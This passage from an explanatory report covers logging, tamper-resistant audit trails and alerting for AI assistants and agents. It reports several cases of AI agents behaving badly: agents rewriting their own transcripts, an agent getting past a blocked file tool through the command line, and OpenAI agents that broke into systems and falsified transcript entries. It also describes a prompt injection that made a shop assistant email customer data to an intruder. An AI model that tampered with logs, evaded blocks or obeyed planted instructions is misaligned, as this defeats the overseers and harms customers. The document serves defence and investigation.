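Customers who want the text of prompts and responses can send requests through a gateway, a program that copies the traffic between their software and the model. Microsoft and the internet company Cloudflare both offer one. Cloudflare's *Logging* page says each entry can include the prompt and the response. Gateways still leave a gap, because they record nothing from applications that contact the model directly.

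According to Microsoft, the audit records of Microsoft 365 Copilot contain more than Azure's default logs, including which files were used for an answer, but they identify messages without including their text. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's records also refer to a conversation stored elsewhere. An investigator can read that conversation only while it still exists, so a retention check has to cover both the audit records and the stored conversations.

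Defaults are this sparse partly because of privacy and volume. Many customers would not want a cloud company to keep copies of their prompts without being asked. AgentCore Gateway connects agents to tools, and AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* warns that a busy gateway can generate thousands of log entries in a short time. AWS charges extra for these entries. But a customer who does not read the documentation may assume that a well-known cloud service records everything an investigation would need.

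### Records split between companies

An investigator might be unable to follow a request even if every company involved logs its own part properly. Suppose the shop's assistant sends email through an outside mail company. For the sofa question of 9 March, the model's provider might have a record of two model calls, while the shop has the question and the reply, and the mail company has the recipient and the text of the email. The provider cannot see whether the email was sent, and the mail company cannot see that a paragraph in a help article prompted it.

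In their review of monitoring problems, Rao and colleagues found the same complaint that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. They also cite legal obstacles to combining this information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and a provider may have promised business customers that it would keep their records private.

The software can split the record further inside one company. Microsoft gives the example of a cache, which stores earlier answers so that a program can reuse them to save time and money. If the shop's assistant answers from a cache, it doesn't call the model, so the provider has no record of that conversation. One answer may also draw on several models, while the history that connects a customer's questions is in a database that none of the models can access.

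A trace number would link the records, but only if the shop's software passes it on and the other companies store it. Matching entries by time becomes unreliable if the companies' clocks differ by a few seconds and the mail company handles dozens of the shop's emails a minute. To check for this gap, the shop can pick one harmless test request, ask each company for its records and try to rebuild the sequence. Doing this before an incident also shows how long each company takes to answer and whether the contract requires it to answer.

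### Telling an agent's actions from a person's

Putting the entries in order doesn't establish who acted. The shop's order system would name the employee even when an agent did the work, while cloud logs sometimes name only the software. In Bedrock's log of model calls, AWS automatically records the account or role that made the request. If the shop's assistant uses one role for everybody, all 2,000 of a day's conversations have the same caller. The shop's software can attach a tag with the customer's account number, but AWS doesn't add one automatically.

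When Copilot reads a file for an employee, Microsoft 365 records a Copilot interaction rather than a file opening, which avoids part of the problem. Korman considers this correct, since the employee did not open the file directly. But an investigator who searches only for opened files will miss everything the employee read through Copilot.

Knowles notes that Copilot Studio's audit log includes an interaction only if the user has signed in, so anonymous users' conversations with a public agent produce no audit entries.

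Giving each agent its own identifier would help, though Rao and colleagues report that the practice is neither standardised nor mature. It also creates a privacy risk, because the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal which person it was working for even when the identifier doesn't.

An operator can test whether its logs distinguish an employee's actions from those an agent takes for that employee. A test employee exports a dummy file twice, once by hand and once through the agent, and a colleague who does not know which is which reads both log entries. If the colleague can't tell which export the agent made, an investigator won't be able to either.

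### AI tools that nobody registered

All these checks assume the organisation knows which AI systems it uses. A member of the shop's support team might paste a complaint containing a customer's name and address into a chatbot on a personal account to get help with the reply. The shop's own AI assistant is not involved, so the shop has no record that the details left the company. If somebody later broke into that chatbot account, the shop would not know which customers to warn.

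Security teams call this shadow AI. Rao and colleagues heard that even staff who have an approved tool may still use personal accounts for certain questions. ITPro cites a report that almost a third of workers use AI covertly, though the report is by Netskope, which sells software for detecting such use. Microsoft can add some use of outside AI applications to a company's audit log by monitoring browsers and network traffic, but the company has to switch this on and pay for each record.

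The shop can look for unregistered tools by comparing its list of approved ones with network traffic, expense claims and the outside applications that employees have connected to their work accounts. It can also test its coverage by sending a harmless sentence to an unlisted chatbot from a work laptop and checking whether a record appears. None of these checks cover an employee's own phone on a mobile connection. The shop has to ask staff about that use, and they are more likely to answer honestly if admitting to a tool leads to its registration rather than a reprimand. A strict ban could widen the gap by leading staff to ask the same questions on their phones instead of on monitored laptops.

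## Protecting logs from alteration, loss and exposure

A complete log is little help to the furniture shop if the intruder can rewrite it. Suppose the shop had recorded tool calls from the start, in a file on the same server as the assistant. An intruder who could run commands on that server might have deleted the lines about the emails, and in April the shop would have found only ordinary questions and answers. The shop could then have concluded that no data ever left, whereas with no log an investigator would at least have known what was missing.

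If an agent can write to its own log, an intruder may not need access to the server, because prompt injection could make the agent erase the evidence. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, lists the integrity of audit trails as a gap and calls for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

### Agents that can edit their own logs

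Many agents do not meet that standard. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that works with the files and accounts on a user's computer, and similar agents. Most of them keep a plain log file that their own tools or third-party add-ons can overwrite.

The researchers tried to tamper with the logs of four such agents by sending the agents messages, without direct access to the computer. They succeeded with OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. IronClaw is a version built for security, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. A sandbox presumably does little to protect a log kept inside it with the agent. The researchers made up to three attempts per agent and required only one to succeed, so the result shows that tampering is possible but not how reliably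 it works.

Coding agents have a similar weakness. Li, Huang and colleagues examined Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026). Each agent saves a transcript of its work in files that its own tools can modify. With permission checks switched off, two of the three rewrote their transcripts. All three also accepted a forged entry as a user message when they resumed a saved session, so someone who can edit the transcript can give the agent instructions. The tests covered one model and particular product versions, and later versions may behave differently.

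### Moving the log out of reach

The basic defence is a separate collector, a program on another machine that accepts log entries from the assistant but does not let it change or delete them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which a service outside the agent's machine approves or blocks each tool call and records every decision. The agent has no access to the service's keys or rules, so it cannot use a tool unrecorded unless it has another route to that tool. Such routes are common. Li and colleagues, for example, found that an agent could complete a file change through the command line after its file tool had blocked the change.

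A collector can also monitor the operating system instead of relying on what the agent reports. Pirch and colleagues recorded file and network activity from the kernel, the core of the operating system, to judge whether their attacks had worked. They had to extend the recorder to every program the agent started, or it would have missed what those programs did. Kernel records show that a program changed a file, but not which help article prompted the change, so the shop would still need the assistant's own log entries.

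The collector protects only the log entries it has received. If the assistant sends entries in five-minute batches, an intruder can destroy up to five minutes of entries before they are sent.

The collector should keep its entries in append-only storage, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Linux can mark a file as append-only, although an administrator can remove the mark. Some cloud storage can lock files for a fixed period so that even the account's administrator can't change or delete them. This also locks in mistakes. If a customer types her card number into the chat and the software logs it, the shop can't remove it until the lock expires.

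Staff roles need similar limits. The assistant's account should only add entries, analysts should only read them, and whoever controls retention should not also run the assistant. Otherwise the head of support could make an unauthorised change to a refund rule and then delete the record of it. The logging system's passwords and keys should also be stored separately. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems in July 2026, they could read 956 secrets, including sensor credentials from its security monitoring tool. Depending on their permissions, such credentials might let an intruder send false data or switch a sensor off.

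An intruder who can't edit the log may try to stop it instead. The aiAuthZ design numbers every entry, so if entry 5,001 follows entry 4,998, two are missing. But a gap shows only when another entry arrives, so the collector also has to raise an alarm if entries stop altogether.

A gap in the logs is hard to interpret when traffic varies. If conversations start independently at an average rate of *λ* an hour, the chance of none starting in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). In the daytime the shop might have 120 an hour, so only about one five-minute period in 22,000 would have no new conversations. At night, with four an hour, the chance is 72%, so an alarm set for five minutes without a new conversation would often go off falsely. It is simpler to have the logging software send a short test entry every minute and to raise an alarm when three in a row fail to arrive. The shop should also count each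 type of entry separately, because tool-call records can stop while the test entries continue.

### A hash chain with three entries

Even with these defences, the shop may want proof that nobody with administrator rights has altered the log. A hash chain can reveal such changes. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and from the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a different text with the same hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" as *h*₀ in their software. The table shows the chain for three entries from 9 March, with short invented values in place of real 64-character hashes.

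| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Assistant retrieves the returns article | *h*₁ = 4c1f | 4c1f |
| *e*₂ | Assistant emails order details to an outside address | *h*₂ = 9a07 | 17d2 |
| *e*₃ | Customer receives the answer | *h*₃ = e35b | b860 |

Suppose the intruder changes *e*₂ to "Assistant looks up a parcel" and leaves the hashes unchanged. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start, gets 17d2 for the second entry and reports a mismatch with the 9a07 in the log. If the intruder replaces 9a07 with 17d2, the program finds the mismatch at the third entry instead, because *h*₃ depends on *h*₂. Deleting *e*₂ also breaks the chain at that point.

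An intruder who can write to the whole log can recompute every hash from the edit onward. The log then ends in b860 and passes every internal check. The shop can detect the change only if it has stored the original final hash, e35b, somewhere the intruder can't write. The shop can also use that copy to detect the removal of *e*₃, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or stores it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history an intruder could rewrite. If the shop stores a hash on the hour and an intruder gains control of the log at 14:50, the intruder could alter the entries made since 14:00. For high-risk uses, *AuthGuard-R* suggests storing the hash after every privileged action, which for the shop could mean every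 refund and every email.

Another defence is to compute the hashes with a secret key. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), a security layer for OpenClaw, does this. An intruder without the key can't produce hashes that match. The defence works only if the intruder can't get the key, so a key stored on the compromised server adds little protection.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software did not log. Before 16 March the shop did not log tool calls, so its record of 9 March would have gone straight from *e*₁ to *e*₃. The second hash would have been H(*h*₁, *e*₃), and every check would have passed, including the comparison with the copy stored elsewhere, because that copy would have been made from the same incomplete log. Numbering the entries would not have revealed the omission either, because only logged events get numbers.

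Chaining takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. If each of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations produced eight events, the chain would add about 8 megabytes a day and less than half a millisecond per conversation.

### Checking a log against a second source

A chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed agent transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, though all the cases they noticed were small tests. A collector would have stored such entries as written, and a chain would have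 protected them from later changes, including corrections.

Investigators therefore need a second record that the suspect system does not control. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the message board the agents had used, so they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Records from an outside company can serve the same purpose. OpenAI could connect its own findings to the break-in partly because Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

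The shop's obvious second source is its mail company, whose daily email count should match the assistant's log. The comparison is useful only if the two records were produced independently, because two copies of a log from the same program would match even if that program had recorded a false action.

### How long the records last

Accurate, complete logs are no use once a company has deleted them. If a company keeps logs for *R* days and discovers an intrusion *D* days after the intrusion began, where *D* is greater than *R*, the company has no records of the first *D* − *R* days. For example, a company that keeps logs for 30 days and finds an intrusion on day 90 has lost the records of the first 60 days, including the break-in.

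A recent experiment shows how long such delays can be. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI hosting companies about two million prompts, each with a unique link or fake password. If anyone later used the link or password, Dragos would know that somebody had read the prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the earliest breach Dragos found began in mid-July and that attackers were still active in November. If a host learned of such a breach in mid-November and kept logs for 30 days, it would have no records of the first three months. If it kept logs for 90 days, it would lack records of the first month. The six months of logs that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems would cover the whole period.

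Deletion also continues while people investigate. If the shop spends two weeks on the day-90 case and leaves its 30-day schedule running, it loses another two weeks of evidence. Staff should be able to suspend deletion at the first credible alert, before they know whether it is serious. The retention period then must cover the detection delay plus the time staff take to suspend deletion.

### Logs as a target

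Keeping logs longer also gives a thief more to steal, and a hash chain does not hide their contents. An agent's log may contain the whole task, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and access details. Customers type in addresses and health problems, employees paste in contracts, and programmers include passwords by accident.

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz took minutes to find a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal software. Wiz did not run intrusive queries, but the database gave visitors full control, so a stranger could presumably have altered or deleted the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025)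 also covered the exposure but relied on Wiz for the technical findings.

A company's conversations can also leak from a supplier's logs. 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, left more than 144,000 chat logs in open cloud storage, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that Cybernews found the files in early August 2026 and that they were secured a month later. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals downloaded them.

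In the Dragos experiment, thieves stole a couple of hundred planted keys to Amazon's cloud, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Together AI, one of the affected hosts, said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential, which an outsider used to download stored samples of prompts from June and July (ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*).

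Dragos also found that some hosts did not honour a setting meant to stop them from keeping any prompts. The shop can't verify from the contract that a supplier deletes data as promised, but it can use the same method and put a fake password in a test conversation. If anyone tried to use the password, the shop would be warned of a leak.

### What privacy costs an investigator

The simplest way to protect logged text is not to keep it, but then a victim may be unable to tell what happened. In 2024 the security company Permiso investigated thefts of access to Amazon's Bedrock service. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that none of the victims had switched on full logging, so they could not see what the intruders were doing with the models. To find out, Permiso had to leak one of its own keys with logging on. Over two days it recorded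 more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all for sexual role-play, and some of the content involved child sexual abuse. A bill or a count of requests would have shown heavy use, but not what the models were being used for.

Companies have several ways to keep text while limiting the harm from a leak, and each takes something from an investigator.

Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. If the shop's software replaced every email address with the word "address", it would protect customers but also erase the best clue in the case, the intruder's address. If it instead gave each address its own code and used the same code each time, analysts could see that one unfamiliar recipient was getting dozens of emails, and a manager with the key could recover the address. Such codes don't guarantee anonymity, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,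 2026) cites research on re-identifying people as a concern about logs of this kind. Redaction also misses secrets in unexpected forms, such as a password that looks like an ordinary word.

Encryption protects a stolen copy of the log, but staff need the key to search the text or run alert rules on it, and they lose the evidence if they lose the key. Encryption can also help with deletion. Removing an old entry would break a hash chain, so the aiAuthZ design puts only a hash of the text in the chain and stores the encrypted text beside it. When the retention period ends, the software erases the text and leaves the chain intact. An investigator can still prove that the assistant sent an email and when, but can't read it. However, if the text is short and predictable, such as an order number, someone with the hash could recover the text by hashing every possible value and looking for a match.

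Tiered access lets most analysts see only metadata and reserves the full text for a few people, but it slows investigations. The analyst who misjudged the alert on 25 March might have recognised the fraud from the text of a single email, but would have needed permission to open it, and more emails would have gone out during the wait. The shop could allow immediate access in an emergency, log it and have a manager review it the next day.

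A company can also keep metadata for a year and full text for only 30 days. If it finds an intrusion 90 days after it began, it can list every email the assistant sent in that time, but it can't read those from the first 60 days. It would have to assume that each of the unreadable emails contained a customer's full order details, and would probably alarm some customers whose data was never leaked.

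Much of the evidence isn't personal, which narrows the conflict. Old versions of help articles and the system prompt, model versions, filter decisions and the history of tool permissions contain little or nothing about customers. The shop could keep all of them for years, and they include the most important piece of evidence in this case, the paragraph that the intruder added on 2 March. Full text carries more risk, so the shop could keep it longest for actions that send data out or move money, and delete ordinary conversations after a month. It would mainly lose evidence of attacks that began with a customer's question and triggered none of those actions. If the shop discovered one of these attacks on day 90, it might know when the attack happened and which account was involved, but not what the attacker had typed.

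## Turning records into alerts

From 16 March, the furniture shop's log recorded every email to the intruder's address, but nobody noticed the address for nine days. The assistant has 2,000 conversations a day, more than the staff can read, so software has to select the few that a person should check. An alert is a message from that software that something may be wrong. All such software misses some attacks and flags some harmless activity, and adjusting it to reduce one of these errors usually increases the other.

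### What the software can measure

Log entries are the most detailed input, because they show individual questions, retrievals and tool calls. Usage counts, such as the number of requests or tokens per account per hour, take less space to store and show sudden changes. Costs rise and fall with usage, but the figures often arrive later. A fall in output quality, such as more answers that customers mark as wrong, can point to tampering that leaves usage unchanged. Network traffic shows which outside machines the shop's servers contact, including any that are missing from the assistant's log.

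An attack may show up in some of these inputs but not others. The emails in March barely changed the shop's token use or its bill, but the theft of an access key could change both. An access key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the model's provider knows whom to charge. A thief with a copy can send requests directly to the provider, and the extra use then appears in the provider's records and the bill but not in the shop's own logs.

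Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its Mandiant business found that one thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports that Google advises security teams to review billing data too, because an accountant may see only an unusually high invoice.

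### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a stated condition holds. For example, the shop could flag any outside address that receives the order details of more than one customer. With tool calls on record from 16 March, this rule would have flagged the intruder's address as soon as a second customer's details went there, instead of on 25 March. Rules run quickly and take little computing power, and an analyst can see exactly why one fired, but they catch only problems somebody anticipated.

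The best alert rules cover events that almost never have a legitimate cause. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had the AI service switched off, and the thieves used stolen keys to turn it on. A rule that reports every such activation needs no threshold and would seldom fire. The same applies to a rule that reports any use of an idle key. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes a prototype that had been idle since November 2025. On 28 April 2026, somebody ran up about $6,000 on its key in 40 minutes. Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards, but the first request was already suspicious because the key had been idle for months.

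Rules with thresholds are harder to set. FOTC, a company that resells cloud services, describes an account whose daily cost rose from about €16 to about €292,000. FOTC found that fixed budget alerts work poorly for accounts that normally spend so little, because even a large percentage increase is a small sum at first. Spending on this account could rise thirtyfold without triggering an alert set at €500. Thieves also test stolen keys with requests too small to set off a spending alert, as one group in Google's research did.

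A different measurement sometimes makes the problem obvious. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another forum user reports a bill of $6,909 for about a month of calls the user had not made. The thief had sent more than a billion requests, and 99% of them returned errors. The average cost of about $230 a day might not alarm a large company, but an alert based on the share of failed requests would presumably have fired on the first day.

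Rules also do badly when they search for suspicious patterns in an agent's actions. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that break their instructions, tested a set of fixed patterns that caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. An analyst would therefore learn very little from an alert.

### Decoys

A decoy is a key, document or account with no legitimate use, so any use of it is a reason for an alert. The fake passwords that Dragos sent to AI hosts were decoys. The shop could leave a fake access key in its code store, or a fake supplier contract in a folder that neither staff nor the assistant has any reason to open. If the assistant could find the contract through its normal search, an odd question from a customer might trigger a false alert.

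Attackers find some decoys within minutes. GBHackers (2025) reports an experiment in which the security company Entro Labs published working Amazon cloud keys on sites such as GitHub. Attackers began probing them after 17 minutes on average, and nine minutes at the fastest. Pillar Security ran a decoy server that imitated exposed AI infrastructure and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days from December 2025 to January 2026.

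Both experiments put the bait where automated scanners look for it. A decoy inside a company could go untouched for years, and that would be little evidence that nobody had broken in. The shop's intruder used only the article editor and the assistant's email tool, so a fake key in the code store would not have revealed the break-in. Decoys cost almost nothing and produce few false alarms, but they are best used alongside other methods. Staff also need a private list of the decoys, and a decoy key should not give access to anything valuable.

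### Adding up small deviations

A thief who uses a stolen key moderately may never cross a fixed threshold. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig strategist Crystal Morin says that such a thief "might fly under the radar", while someone using two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike. Statistical change detection addresses moderate use by adding up small deviations from the baseline until the total is too large to attribute to chance.

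Suppose the shop's key uses an average of 10 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 1 million. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day lies from the average. Let *z*ₜ be the deviation on day *t* in standard deviations, so that a day with 11.4 million tokens has *z*ₜ = 1.4. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*),

and the software raises an alarm when *S*ₜ goes above *h*. Subtracting *k* each day keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the sum never falls below zero, so a quiet month can't offset a later theft. Common choices are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

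Now a thief starts using about 1 million extra tokens a day. The figures in the table are invented but typical, and the sum starts at zero.

| Day of theft | Tokens used (millions) | *z*ₜ | *S*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 9.9 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
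| 9 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 5.9, alarm |

No single day looks strange. A rule that fires at three standard deviations above the average would have missed all ten.

The software company SAS publishes the average delays for this method. The last column below multiplies each delay by the extra daily use, which gives the amount a thief can expect to take before the alarm.

| Extra use per day | Average delay | Tokens taken by then |
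|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | 142 days | 35 million |
| 0.5 million | 38 days | 19 million |
| 1 million | 10.4 days | 10 million |
| 3 million | 2.6 days | 8 million |
| 5 million | 1.7 days | 8 million |

A patient thief therefore gets more than four times as much as a greedy one. The method limits slow theft but does not prevent it.

With no theft, the sum crosses 5 by chance once every 931 days on average, or about every two and a half years. If the shop also wanted to detect falls in use, it would run a second sum in the other direction, and a false alarm would come every 465 days on average. If daily use follows a normal bell curve, the three-standard-deviation rule gives a false alarm about every 741 days. The rule takes 44 days on average to flag a rise of one standard deviation, but only two days to flag a rise of three. Adding up deviations detects small thefts much faster and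 large ones slightly slower, so it makes sense to run both.

The intervals between false alarms shrink quickly when there is more to monitor. A company with 200 keys would have about three false alarms every two weeks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to detecting when a model's output starts to contain invented facts, describes this problem within a single answer. A detector has about 120 chances to raise a false alarm in a 120-token answer, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer requires a rate of roughly 0.01% per token.

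The published averages also assume that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. The statistics company SigmaXL warns that this is unlikely in practice. If the shop estimates its mean from 28 days of data, there is about a one in ten chance that the true mean is at least a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the estimate. An error of that size would cut the average time between false alarms from 931 days to 142. SigmaXL's software also reports how much individual delays vary, because an average of ten days includes some much longer waits.

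Daily use is rarely as regular as the example, either. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that monitoring has to allow for each observation depending on earlier ones. If the shop is busier at weekends, for instance, it should compare Saturdays with Saturdays. There is no official guidance on how large a deviation should trigger an alert, so for now the operator has to choose *k* and *h*. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked for both baselines and "deviation thresholds".

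### When a day is too long

Many thefts of AI access would end before a daily usage total was available. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam) describes a May 2026 case in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed them down. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a small Mexican development company received a bill for $82,314 after roughly two days of theft, when it normally spent about $180 a month on Google's models. Tom's Hardware quotes one of the company's developers complaining that Google lacked "basic guardrails for catastrophic usage anomalies".

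The shop could compute its sum every hour, with a separate baseline for each hour of the day, but with the same settings it would get a false alarm every 931 hours (39 days) on average. Raising *h* to 6 would lengthen this to 106 days and increase the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 hours to 12.4. Even hourly checks are too slow for a two-minute theft. A hard spending limit works better against one because it blocks further requests without anyone having to read an alert. But the limit also shuts down the assistant if a sale brings in an unusual number of customers.

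### Classifiers and language models that read logs

Token counts can't be used to detect a hijacked session of ordinary length, so software has to examine what the agent did. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate attacked sessions from harmless ones. It can catch variants that nobody wrote a rule for, but may fail on attacks unlike its examples. A language model can read log entries with few or no examples and explain its classification, but it costs more to run.

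*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested classifiers on two collections of agent sessions, RAS-Eval and ATBench. RAS-Eval covers 80 tasks with 34 tools, while ATBench has 2,084 tools and subtler attacks. StepShield tested a language model as a judge of agents' runs, in addition to its fixed patterns. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) compared rules and language models on logs from the energy industry, including one system that works through the evidence in stages, guided by a few solved examples. The table gives the share of attacks or rogue runs each method caught and the share of harmless records it flagged.

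| Experiment | Method | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval: 3,797 attacked and 605 harmless sessions | Classifier made of decision trees | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, ATBench: 497 attacked and 502 harmless sessions | The same classifier, retrained | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| StepShield: 8.1% of test runs rogue | Fixed patterns | 86% | 78% |
| StepShield | Language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% |
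| *Detect, Repair and Audit*: 18 attack and 180 harmless stretches of log | Fixed rules | 11 of 18 | 8 of 180 |
| *Detect, Repair and Audit* | Language model, single reading | 13 of 18 | 16 of 180 |
| *Detect, Repair and Audit* | Language model, in stages with examples | 14 of 18 | 5 of 180 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the attacks differ, and with only 18 attacks in the energy logs, a difference of one or two means little. Still, the staged system raised far fewer false alarms than a single reading, and this improvement depended on the examples. A version that planned its work but had no examples caught only nine attacks and raised 12 false alarms.

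Zavrak's results suggest that storing full text makes attacks easier to detect than storing only metadata. With metadata alone (here, tool names, the length of each response and a code derived from the arguments), a neural network scored about 0.64. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the text of the tool calls and responses, the same kind of network scored 0.917, and the decision trees scored 0.975. Most of the attacks changed what the tools received or returned but not which tools the agent used. The shop's intruder caused extra emails, so metadata would probably have been more useful there than in this experiment.

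The network caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of those that changed the input alone. A change to the input, such as swapping one file name for another, looks much like normal variation.

Zavrak also found that a common way of testing detectors overstates their performance. When the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because the classifier had learned to recognise tasks. Even with the tasks kept separate, the classifier may have partly learned one language model's writing style, because all the RAS-Eval attacks targeted that model while the harmless sessions came from eight.

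Classifiers need a lot of labelled data. A network scored 0.944 when all the RAS-Eval training sessions were labelled, but 0.800 when only a tenth were. *TraceAegis* (2025) instead learns an agent's normal sequences of steps and checks new runs against them. It beat several general-purpose language models on its own benchmark, but Zavrak notes that it requires labelled templates for each scenario. An operator that changes its agent's tasks every month would have to keep redoing the templates.

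Delay matters as much as accuracy when an agent can send emails. Zavrak's classifier examines a session after it has ended, so any alert would come after the customer's details had been sent. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, finds that detection is usually reactive in this way. StepShield measures how often a detector raises the alarm early enough for someone to intervene, and its language-model judge scored 89%. A detector that examines each session separately can also miss an attack spread over several sessions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step attacks as a weakness of some runtime methods.

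Language models make recognisable mistakes when they read logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that 18 of 19 false alarms shared by many models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. In one case, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but four of the false alarms involved activity that is hard to classify without knowing more about the organisation. The shop could reduce this problem by giving the model a list of its routine jobs.

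A log can also contain text written by an attacker, such as the paragraph in the returns article. A language model that reads the log may follow instructions in that text, so it should have no tools, and other checks should continue whatever it outputs. Having a second model read all 10 million tokens of each day's traffic would also roughly double the shop's token use. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) avoids most of this increase by running cumulative sums on an agent's behaviour as it works and calling a language model only when a case needs a closer look.

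### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can do very well in tests and still produce almost entirely false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a large service has a million sessions a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions. Each day, it catches 9.9 attacks on average and flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, so about 99% of its alerts are false.

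In general, if a share *p* of sessions are malicious, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are true is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In this example, just under 1% of alerts are true. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes, the service would need 21 people working eight hours a day to find about ten attacks a day. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

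The detectors in the experiments are far from that. At StepShield's 8.1% share of rogue runs, about 60% of the language model's alerts were true. On the service with ten attacks in a million sessions, the same detector would produce about 56,000 false alerts a day. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect directly. One detector scored 0.879 on the ranking scale that Zavrak used. With a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, one alert in 250 would be true.

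The share of alerts that are true also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of that detector's alerts were true if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if all were hard to tell from attacks. A vendor's claim about false alarms is therefore of little use unless the vendor also describes the harmless sessions in its test.

Raising an alert only when two checks both flag a session can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose the large service adds a second check that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. If the two checks' errors are independent, requiring both to fire cuts false alerts from 1,000 to ten a day and true alerts from 9.9 to 8.9. Nearly half the alerts are then true, but the service misses about one more attack a day. If it instead raised an alert when either check fired, it would miss almost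 no attacks but would have about 11,000 false alerts a day.

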